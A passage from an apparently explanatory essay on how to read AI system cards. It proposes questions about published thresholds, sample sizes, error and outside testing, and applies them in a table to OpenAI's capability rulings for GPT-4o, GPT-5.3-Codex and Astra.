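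Both disputes were possible because the companies had published their wording. When a developer doesn't publish a cut-off, a reviewer can complain about the omission but can't show that the threshold decision was wrong.

### Questions for a reader of a system card

A reader can learn a lot about a close call by asking:

- Did the developer publish the cut-off, and did it do so before the test?
- How many tasks and runs is the score based on?
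- How large is the error in the score?
- What result would have counted as a crossing?
- Did anyone outside the company test the same capability?

The next table applies these questions to OpenAI's rulings on GPT-4o's text persuasion and on the cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

| Question | GPT-4o, medium | GPT-5.3-Codex, High | Astra, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cut-off | None, though OpenAI called it pre-registered | None for any of the three tests | None for the six automated tests or the expert assessments |
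| Tasks and runs | 12 comparisons with human writers | On CVE-Bench, 34 challenges with three runs each | 41 known flaws with up to five attempts each, 20 newer flaws, and two real products |
| Error | Not reported for text | Not reported, but probably 3 to 5 points on CVE-Bench | Hard to estimate without results for each flaw |
| What would count as a crossing | Unclear, because OpenAI did not define "exceeded" or say how many wins were enough | Passing all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient", but led to High safeguards | Unclear, because "many" systems has no number |
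| Outside tests | Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of GPT-4o in later trials | Irregular's results were mixed, and a US government centre saw progress after tens of hours | Irregular saw attacks on many real products, but none on "fully hardened" targets |

The missing cut-off matters much more for GPT-5.3-Codex, which only narrowly outscored a model rated below High, than for Astra, which produced working attacks on current software.

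OpenAI could answer most of these questions by adding one table to each system card, as it already does in part for its biology tests.
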